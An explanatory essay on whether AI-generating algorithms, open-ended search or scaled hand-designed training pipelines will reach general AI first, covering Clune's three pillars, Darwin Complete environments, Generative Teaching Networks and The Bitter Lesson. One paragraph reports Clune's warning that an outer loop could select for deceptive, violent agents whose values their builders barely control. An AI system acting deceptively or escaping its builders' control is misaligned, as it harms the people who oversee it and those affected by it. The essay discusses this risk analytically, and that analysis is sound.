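# AI-generating algorithms or scaled hand-designed training: which route leads to general AI?

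## The dispute and the terms it uses

General artificial intelligence (general AI) is, roughly, AI that is at least as smart as a human. Researchers disagree about the quickest way to build it. Most of the field designs learning systems by hand, choosing the neural network's architecture, the rule by which it learns and the tasks it trains on. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, proposed in *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) that an algorithm should take over those decisions. He called this an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA). It would learn the architecture, the learning rule and the training environments, and its output would be general AI. Clune thought this route was more likely than hand design to produce general AI first, though he was far from sure.

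Five years later, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) that any artificial superhuman intelligence (ASI), meaning AI that does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, must be open-ended. Roughly, it must keep producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. This is a claim about what ASI must be like rather than how to build it. Many people in the field think neither idea is needed, because the methods companies already use will suffice given enough computing power. They usually cite Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay on how general methods that exploit cheap computation have beaten methods built on human expertise.

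These positions collide less often than their supporters suppose. To see where they do, it helps to know how a present-day model comes about.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Almost all frontier models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units, with a number called a weight on each connection. Training means adjusting the weights. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes the stages of training.

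Developers first collect text, images and audio from across the internet, then remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and balance the mix of topics and languages. In pretraining, a language model predicts how a passage of text continues, and the training algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but does not reliably follow users' instructions.

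Post-training teaches a model to answer well. Developers may continue training on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task repeatedly and receives a score for each attempt. The score sometimes reflects human preferences between answers, but in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the result. For example, if the task is to write a function that sorts a list of dates, the model writes many versions, a test program runs each one, and the training algorithm makes the choices that led to passing versions more probable. RL also teaches models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, and less from model size alone.

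People make some of the decisions in this pipeline and training makes others:

| Part of the pipeline | What people choose | What training finds |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sources, filters, proportions | Regularities in the data |
| Architecture | The transformer design, number and size of layers | Which parts of an input matter for which others |
| Learning rule | The quantity to predict, the optimiser and its settings | The value of each weight |
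| Internal features | Almost nothing directly | Patterns, from edges and word associations up to faces and literary styles |
| Reinforcement learning | The tasks and the way of scoring them | Strategies for solving the tasks, including the chains of reasoning |

The right-hand column is already long. For example, nobody writes by hand the features that a model uses to recognise a face or a sonnet. Clune wanted to automate the middle column. The boundary between the two is not sharp, since developers now train partly on synthetic data from other models or simulations, and sometimes train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. People still decide when to do so and what to keep. The table describes published practice. Companies disclose little about how they develop their most advanced models, so the division inside a particular laboratory may differ.

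### Compute, loops and open-ended search

Compute is the amount of calculation a job takes, though engineers also use the word for the chips themselves. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The amount of compute doesn't depend on how fast the work is done. Adding up a receipt with forty items takes thirty-nine additions, whether a child or a phone does it. Scaling means improving a largely unchanged method by giving it more compute, more data or more parameters (essentially the weights).

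Much of the dispute depends on the difference between an inner loop and an outer loop. In a school, the inner loop is pupils learning from lessons and mistakes during the year, and the outer loop is the head teacher comparing exam results each summer and rewriting the syllabus. In AI development, the inner loop is a training run. For most of the field's history, human researchers have carried out the outer loop by looking at how one design performed and trying another. An AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) takes over the researchers' role in the outer loop.

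If one training run costs *C* and the outer loop tries *n* designs at full size, the search costs *n* × *C*. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so a thousand full-size trials would cost hundreds of billions. An outer loop therefore has to use small models, or predictions of a design's performance that take little compute, and its findings are useful only to the extent that they carry over to large models. Clune accepted that the approach would need extraordinary compute by the standards of 2019, but he considered its ability to use ever more compute an advantage because he expected the supply to grow exponentially.

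Meta-learning is learning how to learn. Someone who has learned four foreign languages usually picks up the fifth faster, because they know how to memorise vocabulary and what to look for in a grammar. In machine learning, an outer loop trains a learner on many tasks and rewards it for how well it learns a new one. Researchers also use the term for architecture search, because a better architecture makes a better learner.

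Evolutionary search is one way to run an outer loop. A gardener does this by saving seed each autumn from the best tomato plants. On a computer, the search starts with a population of candidate solutions, copies them with small random changes, keeps the copies that score well and repeats. A well-known weakness is that it discards candidates that score badly now but would have led to something interesting. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) describes a remedy called novelty search, which ignores the score and favours candidates that behave differently from those the search has already seen. Starting from simulated two-legged robots that could not walk, novelty search produced robots that walked significantly better, on average, than those from a search that selected for walking. The result is striking, but the simulated world was very small, and the same article concedes that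 such searches stop producing anything interesting within days because the number of ways to walk is limited.

An open-ended algorithm is meant to keep producing new and worthwhile results without a fixed end goal. Popular music develops in a similar way, since no song completes it and each genre becomes material for the next. Stanley and colleagues think the strongest form of open-endedness requires new problems as well as new solutions. Their example is the giraffe, whose way of living became possible only after there were trees. In 2017, they knew of no program that came close to nature in this respect.

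Whether an algorithm is open-ended in this sense depends on what its designers intend. Hughes and colleagues instead define open-endedness by the output and who is observing it, so an algorithm can meet one definition without meeting the other. They count AlphaGo, the Go program that improved by playing against itself, as open-ended to human observers because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that they could then study. But AlphaGo had a fixed goal, winning at Go, and people designed its training.

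### Four claims that people run together

With these terms in hand, four separate claims come into view:

- Feasibility: an AI-GA could produce general AI.
- Speed: an AI-GA would produce general AI before any other route does.
- Necessity: any superhuman AI must be open-ended.
- Sufficiency: present training pipelines, scaled up, are enough.

Clune makes the first two claims with very different degrees of confidence. He calls learning as much as possible the only approach certain to work, because Darwinian evolution has already produced human minds, but he attaches "high uncertainty" to the prediction about speed. The DeepMind group makes the necessity claim. The sufficiency claim has no standard statement. Sutton does not make it in his essay, where he recommends search and learning in general without endorsing a particular pipeline.

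Sufficiency also does not fit neatly into the choice that Clune offered. His alternative to AI-GAs was the manual path, on which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then face the enormous job of combining dozens or hundreds of them. Several blocks on his list, including attention, skip connections, normalisation and complex optimisers, are standard in today's models. But proponents of scaling bet that a modest set of blocks will be enough and that compute will supply the rest, so someone can reject AI-GAs and still share Clune's doubts about the manual path as he described it.

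Let *t*(G) be the date at which an AI-GA would produce general AI, and *t*(P) the date at which the scaled present pipeline would, with either date infinite if that route never produces it. The feasibility claim is that *t*(G) is finite, and the sufficiency claim, for general AI, is that *t*(P) is finite. The speed claim requires *t*(G) to be earlier than *t*(P) and the date for every other route.

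The speed claim therefore entails the feasibility claim, but not the reverse. Both are compatible with the sufficiency claim. For example, if an AI-GA would produce general AI in 2035 and the scaled pipeline would do so in 2045, the speed and sufficiency claims are both true. They conflict only if the defender of scaling also claims that scaling will get there first. Even if scaling failed, that would not establish the speed claim, since researchers might invent the missing pieces by hand.

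The speed claim is ambiguous because how soon each route reaches general AI depends on the effort put into it. The claim may be a forecast of what will happen, or a conditional about what would happen if the AI-GA route received a fair share of money and people. Clune makes the forecast in his paper, and he also calls for investment in AI-GAs because most of the field was committed to the manual path. If funders don't respond, the forecast can fail even if the conditional is true. Clune also expected hand-designed systems to perform better in the near and middle term, so impressive hand-designed models fit his view early on and count against it only as they come close to general AI.

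The necessity claim does not specify a date or a route. A hand-designed system might turn out to be open-ended, and an AI-GA might stall at human level, so the claim neither supports nor undermines feasibility or speed. It is supposed to conflict with sufficiency, through an argument with two premises: any superhuman AI must be open-ended, and scaling present pipelines does not produce open-endedness. Together they imply that scaling will not produce superhuman AI. The second premise is needed because open-endedness might be necessary and still emerge in a model that is large enough or trained on enough tasks.

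Hughes and colleagues assert a version of the second premise. They expected models trained on "passive data" to plateau soon under scaling alone and to fall short of ASI. They do not rule out a sufficient dataset, but they think it unlikely that anyone could collect one efficiently in advance, because producing novelty for an observer means adapting to what that observer has already seen. Their claim is about learning from a fixed body of data, and they list reinforcement learning among the ways to achieve open-endedness. A 2026 training pipeline uses both fixed data and reinforcement learning, so whether their claim applies to it depends on what its reinforcement learning resembles. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the player, so the task keeps getting harder without anyone rewriting it. A set of human-written problems, each with a fixed test, is closer to another static dataset,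 and a model can exhaust it.

The targets also differ, since Clune's claims concern general AI, at human level or above, and the DeepMind paper concerns ASI. Scaling could produce general AI without reaching ASI. Suppose a company scaled up a hand-designed pipeline next year and produced what was widely agreed to be general AI at about human level. The sufficiency claim would then be true for general AI, and the speed claim, read as a forecast, would be false. The feasibility and necessity claims would be unaffected.

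### From a grand challenge to a company

Interest in open-ended algorithms came out of artificial life, a small field whose researchers build simulated worlds of evolving creatures. In December 2017 Stanley and colleagues called on computer scientists to treat open-endedness as a grand challenge in its own right. They suggested that it could be a path to AI, or even the only one, and complained that almost nobody had heard of it.

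Sutton published his essay on 13 March 2019. In a paper later that year, Clune cited the essay in favour of AI-GAs, arguing that they too are simple methods that can use vast amounts of compute. Both camps have since claimed that the essay supports their route.

Large pretrained models had changed the proposal by 2024, when DeepMind's position paper appeared. Clune's algorithm was meant to bootstrap itself from scratch. Hughes and colleagues wanted to build open-ended search on top of models trained on human data, which already encode information about what people find interesting. The first stage of that hybrid uses the training pipeline that AI-GAs were meant to replace.

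Investors backed the idea in 2026. In May, Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) covered the launch of Recursive Superintelligence. The company announced that AI which improves itself through open-ended algorithms is the fastest path to superintelligence. This is the speed claim applied to superintelligence rather than general AI. The founders include Clune and Tim Rocktäschel, who co-wrote the DeepMind paper. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune uses "AI-generating algorithms" and "self-improving AI" to mean the same thing, which is looser than his 2019 definition. Both men have a commercial interest in the speed claim that they did not have when they wrote the papers.

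## What an AI-generating algorithm is

Clune described AI-generating algorithms by contrast with the manual path, which he divided into two phases. In Phase 1, researchers search for building blocks. Most machine learning papers belong to this phase, because they either propose a new block, such as a memory module, or improve an existing one. In Phase 2, the right versions of all these blocks are combined into a single thinking machine. Clune complained that researchers rarely discussed Phase 2, even though their work assumed that someone would eventually do it. He thought it might take a very large team many years, as the Apollo programme did. In a 2023 talk at MIT, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning via Quality Diversity, Open-Ended and AI-Generating Algorithms*, he added that a machine with so many interacting parts would be very hard to debug.

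An AI-GA would make Phase 2 unnecessary, because the algorithm would find both the parts and how they fit together. The outer loop would need a lot of compute, but it would produce a learner that needs few examples. Clune also mentioned a third route, the "mimic path", on which neuroscientists copy an animal brain in as much detail as they can. He didn't expect this route to reach general AI first, because it copies details that a simpler mechanism could replace.

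### The three pillars

Clune called the three things an AI-GA has to learn its pillars, and he considered all of them essential. The most developed pillar in 2019 was the search for architectures. Search algorithms had already found networks that beat hand-designed ones on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, even though experts had been tuning networks for it for years. Clune also noted that animal brains consist of many different modules wired together in particular ways, and he found the idea of designing anything so intricate by hand daunting.

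The outer loop must also produce the learning rule. Clune described two families of methods. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning keeps ordinary gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights in small steps, and searches for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few adjustments. The more radical family uses a recurrent network, which feeds its own activity back into itself and so has a memory. The outer loop sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the network works on a task, and the network's changing activity does the learning. For example, given two slot machines with unknown odds, such a network can try both and then settle on the better one without any change to its weights. Clune liked this idea because the outer loop could in principle discover a better learning rule than any that people have written. The demonstrations were modest. In one of the larger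 ones, a method from his group learned 600 tasks in a row while resisting the usual tendency of networks to overwrite old skills with new ones.

Someone still has to choose the tasks such a learner practises on, so Clune wanted the outer loop to generate the learning environments too, including how success is scored in each one and the order in which the learner meets them. He called this pillar the least studied and probably the hardest, and he knew of no attempt to combine all three pillars.

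An environment generator needs its own objective. The target-task approach, as Clune called it, rewards the generator when learners do better on a chosen test. He thought this could work when the learner is already close to passing, but not for something as distant as general AI. If you gave IQ tests to bacteria, they would all score zero, so you couldn't use the scores to choose which ones to breed. Scores can also reward small improvements that lead to a dead end. So he preferred an open-ended approach, in which the generator keeps producing new environments and general AI eventually turns up as the solution to one or more of them.

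An AI-GA needs a way to choose which new environments are worth producing, but in 2019 nobody knew how to specify this central component. Clune admitted that he had no answer. His best suggestion was that skills from earlier environments should help an agent learn the new one faster than it would from scratch, and that the agent should still have something to learn there. For a robot that can cross flat ground, a staircase meets both conditions. The robot would learn nothing from another stretch of flat ground, and its earlier practice would be useless on a floor that tips over at random. The conditions seem sensible, but Clune had not tested them, and a generator might satisfy them for a very long time by producing ever more elaborate staircases.

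### Darwin Complete environments

Even with the right goal, a generator can produce only what its format allows. Clune and his colleagues built POET, a system that generates obstacle courses for a simulated walking robot. It describes each course by a short list of numbers, such as the roughness of the ground and the width of the gaps. Such a list cannot describe a door, a swimming pool or a game of chess, so POET won't produce one however long the search runs.

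Clune called an encoding "Darwin Complete" if it can express any possible learning environment. The name plays on "Turing complete", which describes a computer that can run any program given enough time and memory. He proposed letting a neural network generate the environment. Recurrent networks are Turing complete, so in theory one could produce anything from a set of labelled pictures to a virtual world with sound, touch and smell.

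Later researchers mostly turned to program code instead. *Evolution through Large Models* (2022) noted that existing encodings could describe any landscape or any maze, but that it was unclear how to extend them to the rest of the world. It proposed computer programs as the general format. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model writes both the environment and its scoring in Python. The paper claims only to be "one step closer" to Darwin Completeness, which would require letting the model install or write any simulator. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also uses a model to write environment code, adjusted to the agent's current abilities, but every environment is a variation on one game-like world, Craftax.

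Any general-purpose programming language can express every environment that a computer can simulate, so the difficulty is finding the useful environments among the vastly greater number of useless ones. Clune worried that his neural generators might be so expressive that nobody could search the space of what they can produce, and he suggested restricting them to worlds that obey our laws of physics. But an encoding with that restriction is no longer Darwin Complete, so making the search feasible may mean giving up the ability to express every environment.

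### Teaching a network with artificial digits

Clune called his neural generators Generative Teaching Networks. Such, Rawal and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Teaching Networks*, tested them on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Clune was one of the senior authors. Each round of the experiment went as follows:

1. The generator turned lists of numbers, each with a label from 0 to 9, into artificial images.
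2. A new learner with random weights trained on 32 batches of 128 of these images, 4,096 in all.
3. The learner then tried to classify real handwritten digits, and the program measured its error.
4. The program traced that error back through all 32 training steps to work out how each of the generator's weights should change.

After the generator had trained for about 2,000 rounds, which took roughly an hour on one graphics processor, learners that spent 32 steps on its images recognised real digits significantly more accurately than learners that spent 32 steps on real images. According to Clune, learning was four times as fast with the artificial images, which he described as "completely unrecognizable and alien". Such and colleagues, however, reported that their artificial digits were often recognisable, though unrealistic, and that the images became unrecognisable in a second experiment,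 with CIFAR-10 photographs. Clune may have been describing earlier runs.

The experiment shows that an outer loop can learn to produce useful training data, but the generator did not invent a task. Training it required 50,000 real labelled digits to test whether the data it produced worked. Such and colleagues attribute the speed to compression, since a real dataset contains many near-duplicates and the generator can produce only the images that are useful for learning. The experiment also did not use the theoretical power that the term Darwin Complete refers to, because the generator had no recurrent connections and produced only small images of digits.

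In another experiment, which combined two of the pillars, Such and colleagues used artificial images as a quick test for 800 random architectures on CIFAR-10. After full training, the best architecture they found misclassified 3.84% of photographs, against 3.88% for a search that used real data. That difference is within the noise, but their search took only 0.67 days of processor time instead of 10. The quick test was rough, however. Its ranking of architectures had a correlation of only 0.36 with the ranking from much longer training on real data, rising to 0.56 among the half it ranked highest. An outer loop without enough compute for full-size trials is subject to errors of this kind.

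### What the definition does not require

People often call AI-GAs an evolutionary approach, but Clune objected to the label. Evolution can run the outer loop, but so can gradient descent, as in the digit experiment, and Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next trial. He also feared the label would lead the many machine learning researchers who had rejected evolutionary methods to dismiss his idea too.

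An AI-generating algorithm doesn't have to be open-ended, though Clune thought open-ended search was its best chance. Someone could give one the goal of passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and the algorithm would stop once it succeeded. Conversely, a program that composed new kinds of music forever would be open-ended without producing general AI.

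An AI-GA still needs some starting ingredients from its designers, which might include certain kinds of artificial neuron and a population of agents in each environment. Clune bet that researchers would need to find fewer of these ingredients than they would need building blocks on the manual path.

### Odds, compute and danger

Clune tentatively predicted that an AI-GA would come first, citing its smaller number of ingredients, the record of learned methods replacing hand-designed ones, and the example of biological evolution. He argued that even someone who gave AI-GAs only a 1% to 5% chance of coming first should want them to receive a matching share of resources.

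He conceded that the manual path uses compute more efficiently, which was an advantage because the compute for an AI-GA did not yet exist. He wrote that his confidence would have risen greatly if vastly more compute had become available overnight. The forecast therefore depends partly on whether compute becomes cheap enough before hand-designed systems reach general AI. He hoped to shorten the wait by working out what the environment contributed to evolution and reproducing only that.

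Clune also warned that his own route was the more dangerous of the two. An AI-GA is an attempt to start a runaway process that ends in an intelligence greater than ours. That intelligence might appear abruptly, when someone combines the right ingredients with enough compute and realises only afterwards what they have made. Its builders would also have less control over its values. If the outer loop made agents compete as animals do, it might select for deception and violence because they help an agent to survive. People also tend to understand a machine better if they have built it piece by piece, though Clune admitted that this advantage might be small because ordinary neural networks are already very hard to understand. He published despite these risks because he expected humanity to pursue the fastest route once it became possible, and thought society would do better to know the risks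 in advance.

### Borderline cases

Strictly speaking, an AI-GA must produce general AI, so a system that has not done so is at most a partial or would-be example. A useful test is whether people or an outer loop determined the system's architecture, learning rule and training environments.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, without human games. Self-play generates training tasks, so Clune counted such successes in Go as support for his third pillar. But people set the rules of the games, designed the network and wrote the learning algorithm. Clune also pointed out that no amount of self-play at Go will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry.

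A language model pretrained on the internet mostly follows the manual path, since people supply its architecture, learning rule and data. But it also meets part of the second pillar as a by-product of pretraining, because it can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, much as that pillar's recurrent networks do. Pretraining has in effect produced a learning rule that nobody wrote. In his 2023 talk, Clune said of the AI-GA's compute-intensive outer loop that "we might call that pretraining nowadays". That overstates what pretraining does, because it does not search over architectures or invent tasks.

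The same talk includes a stronger candidate. A DeepMind team trained a single network on an enormous range of automatically generated tasks, with a curriculum that adjusted their difficulty. The network learned to explore an unfamiliar task and solve it about as quickly as a person. Clune called this a "blockbuster result" and credited it to combining learned learning rules with generated environments. However, the generator could produce only the kinds of task that people had built into it.

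Whether an agent that rewrites its own code counts as an AI-generating algorithm depends on which code it can edit. If it can edit its instructions and tools but not the underlying language model, it may become much better at its job, but the model's architecture, learning rule and training data remain as people left them. If it can also edit the program that trains the model, it has begun to automate the first two pillars, and if it writes its own training tasks as well, it covers all three. Clune now works on agents of this sort. *Jeff Clune CV* lists a 2026 conference paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine, subtitled "Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents".

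A laboratory whose models write most of its code is harder to classify, because the share of code they write does not show which route it is following. If researchers decide which architecture to try and the model only writes the code, the laboratory is still on the manual path but moves faster. If the models propose designs, run the experiments and decide which results to keep, the laboratory as a whole has become an outer loop, regardless of who approves the budget. Most real arrangements will fall between these two cases, and outsiders can seldom tell where.

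### Could the speed claim fail?

Clune anticipated that the manual path might need only a few building blocks, just as physicists have sometimes replaced many pieces of theory with one simple framework. He wrote that the AI-GA approach is itself the search for a set of simple blocks that together produce general AI, "so true unification would validate it".

Taken literally, Clune's remark makes the speed claim very hard to refute. Suppose that in 2029 a company produces general AI from a transformer, gradient descent, text from the internet and a large collection of reinforcement learning tasks written by its staff. Defenders of scaling would say that their approach had worked. The AI-GA side could also claim success under Clune's remark, because a few simple blocks had sufficed. The result would count in favor of the manual path only if general AI required dozens or hundreds of parts that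 people had joined by hand, and hardly any defender of scaling expects that.

Just before the remark about unification, Clune sets a stricter condition, that an approach begins to look like an AI-GA "if everything is being learned from a few basic principles". In the imagined case, people chose the architecture, the learning rule and the tasks, so a great deal was not learned. An approach can have few parts even if people designed all of them. Only the stricter reading fits the three pillars, and it makes the forecast testable, because general AI from the company in the example would prove it wrong. That reading is therefore a better basis for testing Clune's thesis than the remark about unification.

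### The turn to human data

The revised 2019 paper already allowed for some human data. Clune suggested giving the environment generator access to the internet, so that it could build tasks out of real images, textbook problems or videos of people at work. This was an optional way to speed up the process, and the basic proposal was for a learner that begins with almost no intelligence. An article carried by UBC Computer Science (2021) described the goal as "getting AI to make itself". Gormely (2022), in *New Vector Faculty Member Jeff Clune’s quest to create open-ended AI systems*, still described an algorithm that "starts simple and keeps getting smarter".

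Clune's work at OpenAI took a different approach. His team used years of online footage to train a network to play Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building things. The footage doesn't show which keys the players pressed, so the team trained one model to infer each action from the frames before and after it, used that model to label the videos, and then trained a second network to predict the player's next action. After some reinforcement learning, this network learned to make diamond tools, which takes more than 20 minutes of play and about 24,000 actions. Reinforcement learning without the videos made almost no progress. TWIML AI's podcast episode *Accelerating Intelligence with AI-Generating Algorithms with Jeff Clune* (December 2022) still gave the original three pillars but listed the Minecraft project among its resources.

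By the following spring Clune had changed the proposal. At a debate in 2019, the researcher who later hosted his MIT talk had asked how he would build an AI-GA without a computer the size of a planet. In 2023 Clune answered that "we can cheat", by using "the entire body of human knowledge" to bring agents up to roughly our level before the open-ended search begins. In a podcast interview that March, excerpted in Buteau's *Lessons from Jeff Clune*, he called training on human data "a fantastic accelerant". He now counted it as an optional fourth pillar. Without it, an AI-GA would probably take much longer and might produce an intelligence less like ours. He also accepted that an architecture search would have to experiment on small models and try only a few designs at full size.

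In *Jeff Clune*, a January 2025 interview by Machine Learning Street Talk, Clune was still aiming for Darwin Complete search spaces, now with large language models to help explore them.

In the MIT talk, Clune also called AI-GAs "likely the fastest path to AI", a claim similar to the 2019 forecast but about a different method. The new version, like the hybrid that Hughes and colleagues proposed a year later, starts from a pretrained model. This makes the proposal far more practical but success harder to interpret. If such a hybrid reached general AI, defenders of scaling could fairly say that pretraining was mainly responsible. To show otherwise, someone would have to remove the outer loop, use the same compute for more pretraining and reinforcement learning, and get a clearly worse result.

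## The argument that learned methods replace hand-designed ones

Clune's forecast that an AI-generating algorithm will reach general AI first rests largely on a pattern he saw in the history of machine learning. Researchers first try to program a whole system by hand. When that proves too hard, they hand-code some components and let a learning algorithm work out how best to use them. Eventually they have enough data and compute for the algorithm to learn the entire system, which often performs better and is easier to apply to new problems.

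His clearest example is computer vision. Before 2012, many systems for recognising objects relied on hand-made features such as HOG, which divides a photograph into small cells and counts how many edges run in each direction. A standing person produces a characteristic pattern of mostly vertical edges. People wrote the recipe for the features, and the learning algorithm only had to decide which patterns meant "person". From 2012 onwards, deep neural networks learned their own features from the pixels and did better. Clune saw the same change in speech recognition and translation. As an argument for AI-GAs, the pattern runs as follows:

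1. Learned components have repeatedly beaten hand-designed ones.
2. The same will happen to the machinery of machine learning itself, meaning architectures, learning rules and training environments.
3. Enough compute to learn that machinery will arrive in time.
4. So a fully learned route will reach general AI first.

Few people dispute that learned features replaced hand-designed ones in vision. It is less certain that the same will happen to architectures and learning rules, because the networks that won in 2012 learned their features with an architecture and a learning rule that people had designed. Feedback on features also takes much less compute to obtain. At each training step, gradient descent computes which way to move every one of a network's millions of weights, whereas an architecture usually gets a single score at the end of a training run. A method that works very well for learning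 weights may therefore need far too much compute to design architectures and learning rules.

### What "The Bitter Lesson" claims

Sutton found a similar pattern in seventy years of AI research. General methods that exploit computation have far outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge, and he thought the main reason was the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if their compute were fixed, in which case adding their own knowledge is almost the only way to improve a system. But if the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years, and a method that cannot use the extra falls behind one that can.

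He gave four cases. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Twenty years later, search also succeeded in Go, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract in a 1970s competition. In vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed features.

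Sutton thought that building human knowledge into a system always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher, which is why people keep making the same mistake, but that it eventually holds the system back. He ended by asking researchers to stop building in simple accounts of space, objects or symmetry, because the world is endlessly complex, and to build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture this complexity. He wanted agents that can "discover like we can".

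Michael Nielsen, who calls himself a non-expert outsider, objects that the chess case is less clear than Sutton makes it. Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, examined about 200 million positions per second, but it evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from chess experts. One feature gave a rook stuck behind a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn about half the credit it would get for an open file. Deep Blue's developers considered this feature critical in the second game of the match.

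The first program to beat the world chess champion was Deep Blue, a hybrid of search and expert knowledge. AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone and became much stronger than any human, came twenty years later. The order matters for Clune's argument because he forecasts which route will reach general AI first, while the historical pattern is about which method is best in the end. Nielsen makes a related complaint that Sutton's word "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. He guesses that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 computers, though he admits he has no evidence for this.

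Nielsen also collects cases where built-in knowledge still works better. The physicist Kyle Cranmer told him that some problems in particle physics are almost hopeless for standard deep learning until researchers build in the relevant symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggested that the lesson applies mainly where human knowledge is weak or hard to express in mathematics. If so, it should apply to general intelligence, since nobody has a good mathematical theory of it, and to neural network design, where practice is far ahead of theory. Rezende's point may therefore support Clune's argument.

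The premise that enough compute will arrive in time is hard to judge. Nielsen guessed that computing power per unit of cost might still grow a millionfold or more over the next few decades. A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings, which would take about forty years at one doubling every two years. Cheaper compute also helps both routes. If a laboratory can afford a thousand times more compute, it can test a thousand designs at today's size or train one design with a thousand times the compute. The premise favours AI-GAs only if searching over designs is the better use of the money, and neither Clune nor Sutton showed that it is.

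### How both sides use the essay

In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Sutton that people had used his essay to justify scaling up large language models. They take its lesson to be that researchers should keep the method simple and use more compute. In their view, pretraining is the only scalable way anyone has found to use enormous amounts of compute to learn about the world. It replaced decades of work on hand-written grammars with a simple objective, predicting the next piece of text.

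The writer Gwern Branwen, whom Nielsen quotes, saw OpenAI's strategy as a bet that large, simple networks trained with simple reinforcement learning would "meta-learn their way to powerful capabilities". So even an early account of the scaling strategy included learning to learn. Unlike Clune, Branwen expected it to emerge from scale, without anyone setting up a search for it.

Clune cited the essay in support of AI-GAs. He compared hand-designed AI systems with hand-designed vision features, which were more useful than fully learned systems until about 2012 and then fell far behind. People still design the architecture and optimiser of today's language models and write the training data. On this view, learning will replace those parts next.

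Both readings go beyond the text. The essay is about knowledge that researchers build into a system. Text from the internet is hard to classify because it contains much that people have discovered, but no researcher writes it in as a rule. Sutton also didn't call for learned learning algorithms. He wanted people to build in the meta-methods and let those methods discover everything else, whereas Clune wants an outer loop to discover the meta-methods too. Someone could accept the whole essay and still think that people should design the learning rule.

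When Patel asked Sutton whether the essay's lesson would still hold once AI systems could do AI research, Sutton called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not apply to the next seventy years. Clune's argument generalizes from much the same period, so the same caution applies to it.

### Where Sutton and Silver stand now

David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that learning from human data is approaching its limits. They thought that imitation can reproduce many human abilities competently but probably cannot produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects, because human data does not contain new theorems and inventions. They concluded that agents need to generate data by acting, so that the data improves as the agents do.

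Their main example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more through trial and error with the checker. The example supports their case for experience, but because AlphaProof started from human proofs, a defender of today's pipelines could also cite it as a success for human data followed by reinforcement learning.

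Silver and Sutton also wanted rewards to come from the real-world results of an agent's actions. At present a human expert often judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, which they compared to judging a cake by its recipe instead of baking it and tasting it. An agent trained this way cannot discover a better idea that the judge fails to appreciate. They proposed that a neural network should choose which real-world signals to reward, such as exam results for a language tutor, and that user feedback should correct that choice over time. This is in effect an outer loop that learns the reward, an idea Clune included in his third pillar. But Silver and Sutton did not propose searching for architectures or inventing whole environments.

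They believed that "today's technology, with appropriately chosen algorithms" was already a strong enough foundation. This is close to the sufficiency claim but not identical, because they wanted agents that learn throughout their lives from long streams of experience and were not recommending the existing pipeline at larger scale. They expected this work to require new ideas in reinforcement learning.

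Sutton was more critical of language models in his interview with Patel that September. He granted that they are "in some ways" a classic case of the bitter lesson, since they use massive computation. But they also incorporate a lot of human knowledge, and he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the human-knowledge approach losing.

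Patel replied that most supporters of language models also expect future compute to go mainly into learning from experience, but want to start from a pretrained model because a model that already gets some answers right can learn from its successes. Sutton accepted that this isn't bad in principle, but said that in practice it has "always turned out to be bad". He speculated that this is because researchers become attached to the human-knowledge approach. He also objected that a language model has no goal and no way to find out whether what it said was right.

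The objection about goals is strong against pretraining alone but weaker once reinforcement learning follows. Patel pointed out that models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad after training to get problems right. Sutton answered that mathematics is a matter of computing consequences, whereas the empirical world has to be learned. That distinction is real, but it narrows his claim, which no longer rules out goals in systems that start from a language model. The remaining question is how far training with checkable rewards extends beyond mathematics.

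Sutton's own design, OaK, fits neither camp well. According to Amii's summary of his talk, *The OaK Architecture* (2025), all of its parts learn continually and each weight has its own step size, which the system meta-learns. A step size determines how far a weight moves after an error. People normally choose one schedule for the whole network, so OaK would automate part of the learning rule. Sutton told Patel that when deep networks generalise well, it is because researchers fiddled with them until they did, and he wanted algorithms to take over that job. This is close to Clune's second pillar. However, people would still design OaK's overall structure, and the system would learn during its own lifetime, without an outer loop that compares many designs.

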